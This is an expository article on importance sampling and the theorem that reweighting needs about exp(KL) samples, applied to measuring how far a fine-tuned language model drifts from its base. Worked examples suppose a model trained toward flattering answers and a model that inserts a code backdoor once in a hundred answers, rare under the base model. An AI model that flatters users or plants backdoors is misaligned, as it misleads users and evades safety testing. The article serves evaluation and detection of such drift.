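# The sample cost of importance sampling and what it reveals about drift from a base model

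## Learning about one distribution from samples of another

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating averages under one probability distribution, the target, from random draws out of another, the proposal. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, date it to the early 1950s, when it began as a way to reduce the noise in Monte Carlo estimates (averages over random draws). It is still used for that purpose, for example with events so rare that a direct simulation would hardly ever produce one, such as the failure of an insurance company or the electrical blackouts that Owen (2018) mentions in *Monte Carlo*.

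A language model is a probability distribution over strings of text, and training turns it into another one. Let μ be the model before some optimization (the base distribution, here the proposal) and ν the model afterwards (the optimized distribution, here the target). The number of answers needed from the base model to estimate the optimized model's average behavior shows how close the two models are. If a few dozen are enough, the models are close, but if even a billion are too few, the optimized model must put much of its probability on answers that the base model almost never gives. The required number grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence, an average log ratio of probabilities under the two models.

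In most textbook uses of importance sampling, the statistician can choose a proposal that suits the problem. Here the proposal has to be the base model, so the relevant theory takes both distributions as given. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) both take this approach.

### The identity and two estimates

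Let f be any number that one can compute from an output x: its length, its reward score, or simply 1 if it contains a threat and 0 if not. The average of f under ν is the sum of ν(x)f(x) over all outputs. Suppose that μ(x) is positive wherever ν(x) is. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(x) gives

Σ ν(x) f(x) = Σ μ(x) · [ν(x)/μ(x)] · f(x) = Σ μ(x) ρ(x) f(x).

The ratio ρ(x) = ν(x)/μ(x) is the importance weight of x. The ν-average of f therefore exactly equals the μ-average of fρ, which is called the importance-sampling identity. For continuous outputs, the sums become integrals and ρ becomes the density dν/dμ, but the argument is the same.

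The condition on μ matters because if ν can produce an outcome that has probability zero under μ, no number of samples from μ will provide information about that outcome. A language model meets the condition when it samples from its full next-token distribution, which gives every token a nonzero probability, but it may not if the sampling scheme cuts off unlikely tokens.

To use the identity, take n independent draws X₁, …, Xₙ from μ and average:

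Iₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) ρ(Xᵢ).

This plain estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly the ν-average of f, written I(f). What can go wrong is its spread. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the variance as

Var Iₙ(f) = (1/n) [ Σ ν(x) f(x)² ρ(x) − I(f)² ].

The sum in the bracket is taken under ν and still contains one factor of the weight. An output that is common under ν but rare under μ therefore adds a lot of noise, even though the estimate is correct on average.

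Often ρ is available only up to a constant: ρ = Cτ, where one can compute τ but not C. Sanz-Alonso and Wang meet this in Bayesian statistics, where the target is a prior distribution multiplied by a likelihood and then rescaled to sum to one, and the scaling factor is usually out of reach. The remedy is to divide by the sum of the weights:

Jₙ(f) = Σ f(Xᵢ) τ(Xᵢ) / Σ τ(Xᵢ).

The unknown C cancels, giving the self-normalized estimate. Because it is a ratio of two random quantities, it is slightly biased, though for bounded f the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Owen points out that it also requires the proposal μ to be positive wherever ν is, because the denominator has to cover all of ν, while the plain estimate requires this only where ν(x)f(x) is not zero.

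### What the weights measure

The weights ν(x)/μ(x) average exactly 1 under μ, however far apart the two distributions are, since Σ μ(x) · ν(x)/μ(x) = Σ ν(x) = 1. If ν has moved most of its probability onto outputs that are rare under μ, nearly all draws from μ have weights close to zero, so a few must have very large weights to bring the average to 1.

Two divergences summarize how uneven the weights are. The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average of log ρ over draws from ν:

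D(ν‖μ) = Σ ν(x) log ρ(x).

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The chi-square divergence is the variance of ρ over draws from μ:

χ²(ν‖μ) = Σ μ(x) (ρ(x) − 1)² = Σ μ(x) ρ(x)² − 1 = Σ ν(x) ρ(x) − 1.

Putting f = 1 into the variance formula above gives χ²/n as the variance of the average weight, so χ² is the variance of a single weight. By the last form of the definition, 1 + χ² is the average of ρ over ν, while KL is the average of log ρ over ν. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of a log is at most the log of the average, so 1 + χ² ≥ exp(D(ν‖μ)), an inequality that Agapiou and colleagues also use. The gap between the two sides can be wide.

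An example with four outputs can be worked out by hand. Suppose a base model gives one of four answers to a question, and training on user ratings then shifts the probabilities towards flattery.

| Answer | μ | ν | ρ = ν/μ | ν log ρ | μ(ρ − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | −0.208 | 0.15 |
| Hedged | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Joking | 0.09 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.125 | 0.09 |
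| Flattering | 0.01 | 0.22 | 22 | 0.680 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | D = 0.597 | χ² = 4.65 |

Here exp(D) is about 1.8, while 1 + χ² is 5.65. Almost all of the χ² comes from the flattering answer, which accounts for 1% of draws from the base model.

The optimized model's rate of flattery is 0.22, and we can try to estimate it from 100 base draws. With probability 0.37 the sample contains no flattering answer, and both estimates are zero. With probability 0.37 it contains exactly one, and the plain estimate is 22/100, which is exactly right. Otherwise it contains two or more, and the plain estimate is at least 0.44. The plain estimate is correct on average, but a single sample may mislead badly. If the 100 draws were 61 direct answers, 30 hedged and 9 joking, the plain estimate's weights would average 0.785 instead of 1, which would suggest that the sample was missing something. The self-normalized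 estimate removes this warning because its weights add up to one for any sample.

KL divergence is not symmetric. Averaging log(μ/ν) over draws from μ gives D(μ‖ν), which is 0.323 in the example. The flattering answer dominates D(ν‖μ), but it enters D(μ‖ν) with a factor of 0.01 and slightly lowers it. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction for fine-tuning. It calls D(ν‖μ) reverse KL, which measures whether the updated model moves into regions that the reference model finds unlikely, and D(μ‖ν) anchored KL, which measures whether the updated model keeps the behaviors that were likely before. The paper argues that forgetting is often the main worry in fine-tuning, which favors D(μ‖ν). That seems right for lost capabilities. For new behavior that the base model hardly ever showed, D(ν‖μ) is the useful direction, and it also governs how many base samples are needed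 for reweighting.

### Whole answers and their tokens

Weights become extreme most easily when they are products of many factors. Owen illustrates this by estimating the probability that a software project of ten tasks with random durations takes more than 70 days. To see more long projects, he drew every task's duration from a distribution with four times its original mean. The weight of each simulated project was then a product of ten ratios, one for each task. One of the 10,000 draws held 43% of the total weight, and the effective sample size (roughly, the number of equally weighted draws the sample is worth) was about 4.9. When he stretched only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, the other six ratios equaled 1 and the results were acceptable.

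An answer from a language model has hundreds of factors rather than ten. Models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. As Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, set out, the probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, times the probability of stopping at the end. Dividing the optimized model's product by the base model's gives

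ρ(y) = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T, and so log ρ(y) = log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_T,

where r_t is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token at position t, and the last factor belongs to the end-of-string symbol. Log weights add up over tokens. Averaged over ν, the same sum splits D(ν‖μ) into one term per position. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) relies on this chain rule to get a usable measure of distance from a reference model, because the worst-case ratio between the two models is "extremely large and essentially impossible to compute".

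Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* that if the ratios at different positions are independent, then 1 + χ² for the whole answer is the product of the 1 + χ² values at each position. KL adds across positions instead. Real tokens are not independent, but the formula gives a fair idea of how fast the weights spread out.

In a toy example, a model picks one of two tokens at each of 500 positions. The base model gives each token probability 0.5, and the optimized model gives 0.55 to one and 0.45 to the other. The difference at a single position is too small to notice. The ratio there is 1.1 or 0.9, the chi-square is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.005 nats. Over the whole answer, D(ν‖μ) is 2.5 nats, and 1 + χ² is 1.01 to the power 500, or about 145. The median answer from the base model has 250 tokens of each kind and a weight of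 0.08, although the average weight over base-model answers is 1. The median answer from the optimized model has a weight of about 12. The largest possible weight is about 5 × 10²⁰, but it belongs to an answer made up entirely of the favored token, which no one will ever draw.

QuantEcon's economics lecture *Computing Mean of a Likelihood Ratio Process* describes the same behavior in general terms. A running product of likelihood ratios has mean 1 at every length, but its distribution grows so skewed and long-tailed that the mean is hard to estimate by simple simulation. In the toy model, the average weight of 100 base answers has a standard deviation of about 1.2 around its true value of 1.

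Some questions do not need the whole product. If f depends only on the first t tokens, the product of the later ratios has mean 1 given those tokens, so it adds only noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that dropping it introduces no bias and strictly reduces the variance of the weight whenever the models differ at some later position that the sampling model can reach. In the toy model, this reduces the weight variance from 144 to 0.64 for a question about the first 50 tokens. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes correcting each token by its own ratio alone as standard practice in training, because the full product suffers from "severe variance for long sequences". This gives steadier estimates, but it does not correct for the earlier tokens having been drawn from the sampling model, so the identity no longer holds exactly.

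### Comparing a model with its base

All of this assumes that we know the probability of an output under both models. Anyone who can run both can get these probabilities easily. Re and colleagues note that sampling already produces next-token probabilities, and scoring the same text under the other model takes one more pass. An outsider who sees only the text of the answers cannot compute the weights. μ and ν are distributions over answers to a given prompt, so a figure for a whole model is an average over some collection of prompts.

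Developers already make one such comparison routinely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a reward meant to capture human preferences, the objective includes a penalty on the KL divergence from a reference model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that the reference is typically the model before fine-tuning, and that the penalty is meant to prevent over-optimization of the reward and keep the text fluent. Computing the divergence exactly would require summing over infinitely many strings, so developers usually estimate it by drawing answers from ν and averaging log ρ. This estimate is unbiased, but it can be negative, which the true divergence never is.

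Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by replacing each sampled token's log ratio with the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at that point. They claimed to prove that this never increases the variance. Re and colleagues have since found a counterexample, although the method lowered the variance for every pair of models they tested.

Estimating D from optimized answers is far easier than reweighting base answers, because it averages log weights, which are sums, instead of weights, which are products and vary far more. In the toy model, 100 answers from ν give D = 2.5 with a standard error of about 0.2. As we saw, 100 base answers are too few to estimate even the average weight reliably.

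Trying to reweight the base model's answers is still useful, because failure indicates that the optimized model often gives answers the base model rarely gives. Let A be the set of outputs whose weight is at least M. Since μ(x) = ν(x)/ρ(x), the base model's probability of A is at most ν(A)/M. If half of the optimized model's answers have weights of 1,000 or more, the base model gives such answers at most once in 2,000 attempts on average. Safety testing and other use of the base model would then have revealed very little of what the optimized model does half the time.

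An answer's weight measures how much more likely the optimized model is to give it than the base model, so someone still has to read the answer to judge whether it is bad. A model trained to end every reply with the same obscure proverb would have huge weights and do no harm, while a model that raised the probability of a harmful answer from 5% to 10% would give it a weight of only 2.

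## Why the sample size is about the exponential of the KL divergence

On average, at most one in M draws from the base distribution μ has weight M or more. Write L for D(ν‖μ), and suppose that log ρ hardly varies over draws from ν. Then nearly every output of ν has a weight close to e^L, so μ produces such outputs about once in e^L draws. A much smaller sample from μ will usually contain none of them, and reweighting can't add them, which suggests that importance sampling needs at least about e^L draws.

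Chatterjee and Diaconis turned this into a theorem. They became interested after the computer scientist Donald Knuth asked how far to trust an estimate he had made by importance sampling. He was counting the paths that cross a 10 × 10 grid from corner to corner without visiting any point twice, and his running estimate fluctuated hugely before he arrived at about 1.6 × 10²⁴. An exact computation later showed that this was surprisingly accurate. The accuracy seemed hard to explain, because studies of simpler versions of the problem confirmed the extreme variability.

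### The theorem

Let Y be a random draw from ν, and let ‖f‖ be the square root of the average of f(Y)². If f takes only the values 0 and 1, ‖f‖ is at most 1. As before, I(f) is the true average of f under ν, and Iₙ(f) is the plain estimate based on n draws from μ. E stands for expected value and P for probability.

Theorem 1.1 has an upper half and a lower half. If n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then for every f

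E|Iₙ(f) − I(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ · [ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ρ(Y) > L + t/2) ].

If instead n = exp(L − t), then for every δ between 0 and 1

P(Iₙ(1) ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log ρ(Y) ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ).

Iₙ(1) is the plain estimate for the constant function 1, which is the average weight in the sample. The correct value is 1, so the lower half bounds the chance that the estimate comes anywhere near 1.

Each bound contains an exponential term, which shrinks as n moves away from e^L, and the probability that log ρ(Y) differs from its average by more than t/2. When log ρ(Y) stays close to L, both terms are small for a moderate t, so the estimate is good for n well above e^L and bad for n well below it. If log ρ(Y) varies a lot, t has to be large before the bounds are useful.

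### Why more draws are enough

The upper half is hard to prove because a few enormous weights can make the variance of Iₙ(f) huge or even infinite. Chatterjee and Diaconis avoid this by cutting off the weights at a = exp(L + t/2), which is halfway between e^L and n on the logarithmic scale. They use this cutoff only in the proof, and the estimate still includes every weight.

Let h equal f on outputs with ρ ≤ a and 0 on the rest. By the triangle inequality,

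|Iₙ(f) − I(f)| ≤ |Iₙ(f) − Iₙ(h)| + |Iₙ(h) − I(h)| + |I(h) − I(f)|.

The last term is the error from ignoring the heavy outputs in the true average. It is at most the ν-average of |f| over outputs with ρ > a. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average of a product by the root of the product of the average squares. Applied to |f| and the indicator of ρ > a, it gives

|I(h) − I(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ √P(ρ(Y) > a).

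The term |Iₙ(f) − Iₙ(h)| is the same loss, computed from the sample. Its expected value is at most the μ-average of ρ|f| over the heavy outputs, which equals the ν-average of |f| over them by the importance-sampling identity, so the same bound applies. Adding the two bounds gives the factor 2 in the theorem.

That leaves the middle term, the sampling error of the part with moderate weights. An average absolute deviation is never larger than the standard deviation, so

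E|Iₙ(h) − I(h)| ≤ √( E[ρ(X)² h(X)²] / n ),

where X is a draw from μ. On the outputs that h keeps, ρ² is at most aρ. Replacing one factor of ρ by a leaves the μ-average of ρf², which is the ν-average of f², or ‖f‖². The middle term is therefore at most ‖f‖ √(a/n). Since a/n = exp(−t/2), its square root is exp(−t/4), and adding the three bounds gives the theorem.

The cut has to be high enough that ν rarely produces anything above it, but far enough below n that no single draw can dominate the average.

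### Why fewer draws fail

For the lower half, let n = exp(L − t) and put the cut at a = exp(L − t/2), which is now above n and below e^L. The weights are nonnegative and average 1 under μ, so Markov's inequality gives μ(ρ > a) ≤ 1/a. The chance that at least one of n draws has a weight above a is therefore at most n/a = exp(−t/2). For large t, the sample almost certainly contains no such weight.

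Suppose no sampled weight exceeds a. The average weight then equals the truncated average, in which every weight above a is replaced by zero. By the importance-sampling identity, the truncated average has expected value P(ρ(Y) ≤ a), the probability under ν of outputs with weight at most a. By Markov's inequality again, the truncated average reaches 1 − δ with probability at most P(ρ(Y) ≤ a)/(1 − δ). Adding the probability that some sampled weight exceeds a gives the bound for the original average, which completes the proof.

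If log ρ(Y) stays close to L, ν has little probability below the cut, so the average weight in a typical sample is close to 0 instead of 1. The expected value of this average is still 1 because rare samples include a huge weight.

Chatterjee and Diaconis state this half as a probability because a proof that too few draws fail has to show that the estimate is bad in typical samples. A large variance does not show this, since Iₙ(f) can be close to I(f) in almost every sample and still have a huge variance because of a few samples where it is far off.

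The constant function f = 1 is the worst case, and some other functions need fewer draws. If f is zero on all the heavy outputs, for example, missing them does not make the plain estimate worse. The theorem therefore gives the sample size needed to cover any reasonable f.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) reaches a similar lower limit by a different argument. If we divide n weights by their sum, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most log n, a value reached only when one draw holds all the weight. A weighted sample of size n therefore cannot have a divergence of more than log n nats, which again suggests n ≥ e^L. The chi-square divergence is at most n − 1, and the same paper finds that n of the order of χ² is necessary for accuracy over a different class of functions. How many draws are enough therefore depends on which functions we want to average.

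### One hundred coin tosses

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the theorem with two binomial distributions. Let μ be the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and ν the number in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. The log weight of a result with x heads is

log ρ(x) = x log(0.7/0.5) + (100 − x) log(0.3/0.5).

Under ν the average x is 70, so L = 70 log 1.4 + 30 log 0.6 = 8.23 nats, and e^L is about 3,700. The average weight under ν, which is 1 + χ², is (0.7²/0.5 + 0.3²/0.5)¹⁰⁰ = 1.16¹⁰⁰, or about 2.8 million. With that many samples, the plain estimate of 1 has a standard deviation of about 1. The variance calculation therefore gives a sample size about 750 times e^L.

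Each additional head multiplies the weight by 7/3, which adds 0.85 to its logarithm. The number of heads under ν has a standard deviation of 4.6, so log ρ(Y) has a standard deviation of about 3.9. One standard deviation either side of L corresponds to sample sizes from about 77 to 180,000, a wide range around 3,700.

| Heads, at least | Weight at that number | Share of ν | Base draws per occurrence |
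|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 35 |
| 65 | 54 | 0.88 | 570 |
| 70 | 3,700 | 0.55 | 25,000 |
| 75 | 260,000 | 0.16 | 3.5 million |
| 80 | 18 million | 0.02 | 1.8 billion |

With 3,700 draws from the fair coin, there is an 86% chance that none has 70 heads or more, although ν puts 55% of its probability there. When none does, the weights average about 0.45 instead of 1. Even with a million draws, there is a 75% chance that none has 75 heads or more, where ν puts 16% of its probability.

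Chatterjee and Diaconis present the example as a case where the variance leads to needlessly large samples. For 100 tosses, the gap between 3,700 and 2.8 million is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because 3,700 draws are plainly too few for an accurate estimate. The advantage of the KL figure is that it grows more slowly. Each toss adds 0.082 to L and 0.148 to the logarithm of 1 + χ². For 1,000 tosses the two figures are e^82 and e^148, a gap much larger than the uncertainty about where in the window to stop.

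### A cut-off on the logarithmic scale

Let s be the typical size of the fluctuations of log ρ(Y). The theorem places the required sample size between exp(L − O(s)) and exp(L + O(s)), where O(s) means a modest multiple of s. For N coin tosses, L is proportional to N, while s is proportional only to √N. With 10,000 tosses, L is 823 and s is 39. If we plot the estimate's quality against (log n)/L, the change from failure to success happens in an ever narrower band around 1 as N grows. Chatterjee and Diaconis call this a cut-off.

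The theorem fixes the exponent to within a few percent but leaves the number of draws uncertain by many orders of magnitude. A fluctuation of 39 nats corresponds to a factor of about 10¹⁷ in the number of draws, and that factor grows with N.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) has since clarified what happens inside the window. For a sequence of ever harder problems, it shows that the average weight converges to 1 if and only if ρ(Y)/n converges to 0 in probability. This means that for every fixed ε > 0, the share of ν on outputs with weights above εn has to vanish. The "if" direction follows from the proof above with the cut at a = εn and f = 1, because the moderate weights then contribute an error of at most √ε and the heavy ones at most 2P(ρ(Y) > εn).

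If the fluctuations grow without limit and have no upper bound relative to s, as in the coin example, a sample of size exp(L + cs) fails for every fixed c. Beh and colleagues show that n has to be exp(L + t) with t much larger than s. For many tosses the fluctuations are close to normal. With n = exp(L + cs), the draws cover the part of ν with weights well below n and miss the part with weights well above it, so the average weight settles near the probability that a standard normal variable is below c. That probability is 0.50 for c = 0, so e^L draws find about half of the target, and it rises to 0.84 for c = 1 and 0.98 for c = 2.

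This explains why 100 base answers were too few to estimate the average weight reliably in the toy language model with 500 two-way token choices. Its KL divergence L is 2.5 nats, so e^L is only about 12. But the standard deviation of log ρ(Y) is 2.2, and going two standard deviations above L takes e^(2.5 + 4.4), or roughly 1,000, draws. The small KL divergence correctly suggests that the models are close, but e^L draws are too few for a reliable estimate.

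Beh and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no assumption about the fluctuations. It is enough that log n becomes much larger than L. The reason is that log ρ(Y) cannot be very negative on average. Its negative part averages at most 1, so its positive part averages at most L + 1, and Markov's inequality gives

P(ρ(Y) ≥ M) ≤ (L + 1) / log M.

Because the bound is so general, it requires a very large M. When L is 8.23, M must be e^92 for the bound to guarantee that less than a tenth of ν has a weight above M.

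Chatterjee and Diaconis think their theory may not be very useful in practice, because computing D(ν‖μ) requires detailed knowledge of ν, and people use importance sampling when they lack that knowledge. This objection is weaker for two language models that one can run, because the optimized model's answers used to estimate L also show how widely log ρ(Y) varies. From the same answers, one can estimate what share of the optimized model's answers have weights too large for a given number of base draws, unless that share is too small for the sample to measure.

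### How loose the error bounds are

The theorem gives the approximate sample size required, but it is a poor guide to the error at a given n. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn that their upper bounds may not be tight and that they did not try to find the best ones, "especially of the type that is relevant to practitioners".

The warning matters because the exponential term alone, e^(−t/4), falls to 0.1 only when t reaches 9.2, which multiplies the sample size by 10,000. Halving the term from there multiplies the sample size by another 16. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, point out that the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4), while the ordinary Monte Carlo error shrinks as n^(−1/2) whenever the variance is finite.

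In the coin example, 10,000 times e^L is about 37 million draws. The exponential term is then 0.1, but the other term is still 0.67, so the theorem guarantees only that the average error of Iₙ(1) is below 0.77. The variance formula gives a better guarantee for the same sample, a root-mean-square error of 0.27. Guaranteeing an average error of 0.1 takes trillions of draws by the theorem and 280 million by the variance formula.

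Part of this waste is easy to remove. For f = 1, the lost share of ν is P(ρ(Y) > a), so the Cauchy–Schwarz step is unnecessary and the square root in the theorem disappears. Li and colleagues use this version, which lowers the requirement in the coin example to about three billion draws, still more than the variance formula gives. When the variance is finite and computable, there is no reason to prefer the theorem's bound for setting a sample size. The theorem is useful because it also gives a matching lower bound, and because it applies when the variance is infinite or too large to reflect how typical samples behave.

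### The self-normalized estimate

Theorem 1.2 gives essentially the same threshold for the self-normalized estimate Jₙ(f). For n = exp(L + t), let

ε = [ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ρ(Y) > L + t/2) ]^(1/2).

Then the error |Jₙ(f) − I(f)| is at least 2‖f‖ε/(1 − ε) with probability at most 2ε. The proof writes Jₙ(f) as Iₙ(f)/Iₙ(1). By Theorem 1.1 and Markov's inequality, the numerator is within ‖f‖ε of I(f) and the denominator is within ε of 1, each with probability at least 1 − ε. If both hold, the ratio satisfies the bound. The extra square root makes the guarantee even weaker, so reaching ε = 0.1 takes at least 10⁸e^L draws.

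The lower half needs a different test function, because the self-normalized estimate of the constant 1 equals 1 for any sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis choose the function that is 1 on outputs with log ρ ≤ L − t/2 and 0 on heavier ones. Its true average is P(log ρ(Y) ≤ L − t/2), which is close to 0 if log ρ(Y) stays close to L. With n = exp(L − t) draws, the probability that the sample contains a heavier output is at most e^(−t/2). If it contains none, the estimate is exactly 1.

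In the coin example, we can use 3,700 draws from the fair coin to estimate how often the biased coin gives fewer than 70 heads. The true probability is 0.45, but in 86% of samples of this size the self-normalized estimate is 1, and there is no low average weight to indicate the error.

### Why the cost grows with the size of the system

The coin example belongs to a large class of distributions for which L has a simple formula. An exponential family, or Gibbs measure in physics, gives an output x a probability proportional to exp(−βH(x)). In physics H is the energy and β the inverse temperature. Let Z(β) be the sum of exp(−βH(x)) over all x, and let F(β) = log Z(β). If μ is the member of the family at β₀ and ν the member at β, then

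log ρ(x) = F(β₀) − F(β) − (β − β₀)H(x).

Differentiating F shows that the average of H at β is −F′(β) and its variance is F″(β). Averaging log ρ over ν and taking its standard deviation therefore gives

L = F(β₀) − F(β) − (β₀ − β)F′(β), and σ = |β₀ − β| √F″(β).

Since F″ is a variance, it is never negative, so F is convex. L is the height of F at β₀ above its tangent line at β. This height grows as the two parameters move further apart, and the required sample size grows with it.

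Chatterjee and Diaconis combine this with Theorem 1.1 and Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance of a deviation using the variance. With n = exp(L + rσ) draws, the average relative error in estimating Z(β) is at most e^(−rσ/4) + 4/r. With n = exp(L − rσ) draws, the chance that the estimate is at least 1 − δ times the true value is at most e^(−rσ/2) + 4/((1 − δ)r²).

For N independent spins, each +1 or −1, with H equal to minus their sum, F(β) = N log(2 cosh β). This gives

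L = N [ log(cosh β₀ / cosh β) − (β₀ − β) tanh β ], and σ = √N |β₀ − β| / cosh β.

With N = 100, the spins behave like the fair coin at β₀ = 0 and like the biased coin at β = 0.424, and the formulas give 8.23 and 3.9.

The log weight is a sum with one term for each spin, and each term has the same positive average under ν, so L is proportional to N. The terms vary independently, so their fluctuations partly cancel and σ grows only as √N. Independence is not essential, since Chatterjee and Diaconis find the same growth rates for L and σ in the one-dimensional Ising model, where neighboring spins tend to align. They also prove a general cut-off for large systems, provided that β is not at a first-order phase transition, where log ρ need not be concentrated.

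A language model's log weight is likewise a sum over tokens. If training changes the next-token probabilities by a similar amount throughout an answer, L grows in proportion to length. In the toy model, with the same small change at each token, lengthening the answer from 500 tokens to 5,000 raises e^L, roughly the number of samples needed for reweighting, from 12 to an impractical 75 billion or so.

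Size does not always have this effect. Chatterjee and Diaconis also consider paths through an m × m grid that move only up or to the right. The target gives every path the same probability. Under the proposal, a fair coin decides each step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which only one direction is possible. The two distributions differ mainly in how soon the path reaches an edge. Here e^L is only about √(πm)/4, or 44 for a grid of 10,000 by 10,000, although the number of paths is enormous. The required sample size depends on the divergence that accumulates along the way, however many outputs there are.

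### When the quantity of interest is a rare event

Suppose we want to estimate ν(A), the probability of an event A under the target. If ν(A) is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a tiny absolute error but is useless. Theorem 1.3 therefore deals with the ratio of the estimate to the true value.

Let ν_A be the target conditioned on A, which means that it keeps only the outputs in A and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Its weight relative to μ is ρ_A = ρ/ν(A) on A and zero elsewhere. The ratio Iₙ(1_A)/ν(A), where 1_A is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, is then simply the average of ρ_A over the sample. This is the plain estimate of 1 for the target ν_A, so Theorem 1.1 applies with ν_A in place of ν. The required sample size is about exp(L_A), where

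L_A = D(ν_A‖μ) = log(1/ν(A)) + the average of log ρ(Y) given that Y is in A.

The two figures can be far apart. In the four-answer example, e^L was only about 1.8. But the flattering answer had probability 0.22 under ν and a weight of 22, so L_A = log(1/0.22) + log 22 = log 100, and estimating its rate to within a reasonable factor takes on the order of 100 draws.

It also takes 100 base draws on average to see one flattering answer. Beh and colleagues prove that exp(L_A) is never smaller than this number of draws, because μ(A) ≥ exp(−L_A) for any event A. The two are equal when all outputs in A have the same weight. If the weights within A vary, seeing the event many times may not be enough, since the draws can all come from the part of A that is most likely under the base distribution. For example, a base model might often produce mild forms of a behavior while the optimized model mostly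 produces severe ones.

A statistician who can choose μ can estimate the probability of a rare event with far fewer samples. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 fair tosses is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so direct simulation would need more than 10¹⁶ draws to see one case. If we instead toss a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads and reweight, L_A is about 1.65 and exp(L_A) is only about 5. Chatterjee and Diaconis use the same example but print sample sizes of 10⁴⁵ and 10²⁸, which are both far too large, apparently because an exponent has the wrong sign where they apply Stirling's formula.

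Li and colleagues apply the theorem to a harder problem of this type. They study systems driven by random noise, such as a model of water waves, and estimate the probability that some quantity exceeds a high threshold. As the variance v of the noise shrinks, this event becomes exponentially rare. Direct simulation corresponds to μ = ν, in which case all outputs in the event have the same weight 1/ν(A), so log ρ_A does not fluctuate and the critical sample size is exactly 1/ν(A).

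The standard remedy is to shift the center of the noise to the most likely way for the event to occur. For this proposal, Li and colleagues show that L_A grows like ½ log(1/v), so the critical sample size grows only as 1/√v. They also find that the variance of the log weight approaches a constant. The window around exp(L_A) therefore stays within fixed factors as the event becomes rarer, unlike the window for coin tosses. A new proposal that follows the shape of the event more closely reduces L_A to zero in the limit, so a bounded number of draws is enough.

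They also did the variance calculation and found the same growth rate of 1/√v for the standard proposal. When the boundary of the event is flat, the KL figure is 2/e, or about 0.74, times the variance figure, which is the number of draws at which the standard deviation of the estimate equals the probability being estimated. The gap widens as the boundary curves towards the most likely states of the system. The variance figure can then grow without limit while the KL figure stays finite, because averaging the logarithms of the weights reduces the effect of the few enormous weights that dominate the variance.

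## When the KL divergence alone misstates the cost

The figure of e^L draws, where L is D(ν‖μ), relies on log ρ(Y) staying close to its average L when Y is drawn from ν. This holds when log ρ(Y) is a sum of many small terms, as with the coin tosses, but not when ν differs from μ by a rare but drastic change in behavior.

Suppose a base model writes code with a certain backdoor once in a billion answers. After training it does so once in a hundred answers and otherwise behaves as before. Let A be the set of backdoored answers. Within A, and among all other answers, the relative probabilities stay the same. The weight is then 0.01/10⁻⁹ = 10⁷ for every answer in A and almost exactly 0.99 for every other answer, so

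D(ν‖μ) = 0.01 · log 10⁷ + 0.99 · log 0.99 = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

Here it takes a billion draws from the base model, on average, to see one backdoored answer, although e^L is 1.16, which suggests that one or two would be enough. The toy language model with 500 two-way token choices had a higher KL divergence, 2.5 nats, but needed only about 1,000 draws, so ranking the two cases by KL divergence puts them in the wrong order.

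The log weight is −0.01 for 99% of the optimized model's answers and 16.1 for the rest. L averages these to 0.151, though no answer has a log weight near that. Making A ten times rarer under the base model adds only 0.023 nats to L. If the base probability of A were 10⁻³⁰, the divergence would still be only 0.63 nats.

This example is consistent with Theorem 1.1 of Chatterjee and Diaconis because the theorem's error bound includes the term 2√P(log ρ(Y) > L + t/2), which stays at 0.2 here until n reaches about 10¹⁴. The small sample size is still adequate for some purposes. If f lies between 0 and 1, leaving out A changes the average of f by at most 0.01, so a few hundred draws are enough to estimate, for example, the share of answers in French to within a few percentage points.

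The problem arises when the error has to be below 1%. If K of the n draws fall in A, the average weight is 0.99 + 10⁷K/n. With 10 million draws, K is zero in 99% of samples and the average is 0.99, but a single draw in A raises it to 1.99. For the average to be reliably within 0.5% of 1, K has to be within 50% of its expected value, n/10⁹, which takes several billion draws.

Someone who knows the exact weights could notice that they all equal 0.99 and conclude that 1% of ν is missing. If the weights are known only up to a constant, they look the same as if training had changed nothing.

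### Coverage

A better summary for such cases is the coverage at M, the share of ν on outputs whose weight is at least M:

Cov_M(ν‖μ) = ν(ρ ≥ M).

The name is a little confusing, because a high value means the base distribution covers ν poorly. In the backdoor example, Cov_M is 0.01 for every M from 1 to 10⁷ and zero above that. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that the coverage at all values of M gives the whole distribution of log ρ under ν, while the KL divergence gives only its mean.

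They also show how much the mean reveals about the tail. For M > e,

Cov_M(ν‖μ) ≤ D(ν‖μ) / (log M − 1).

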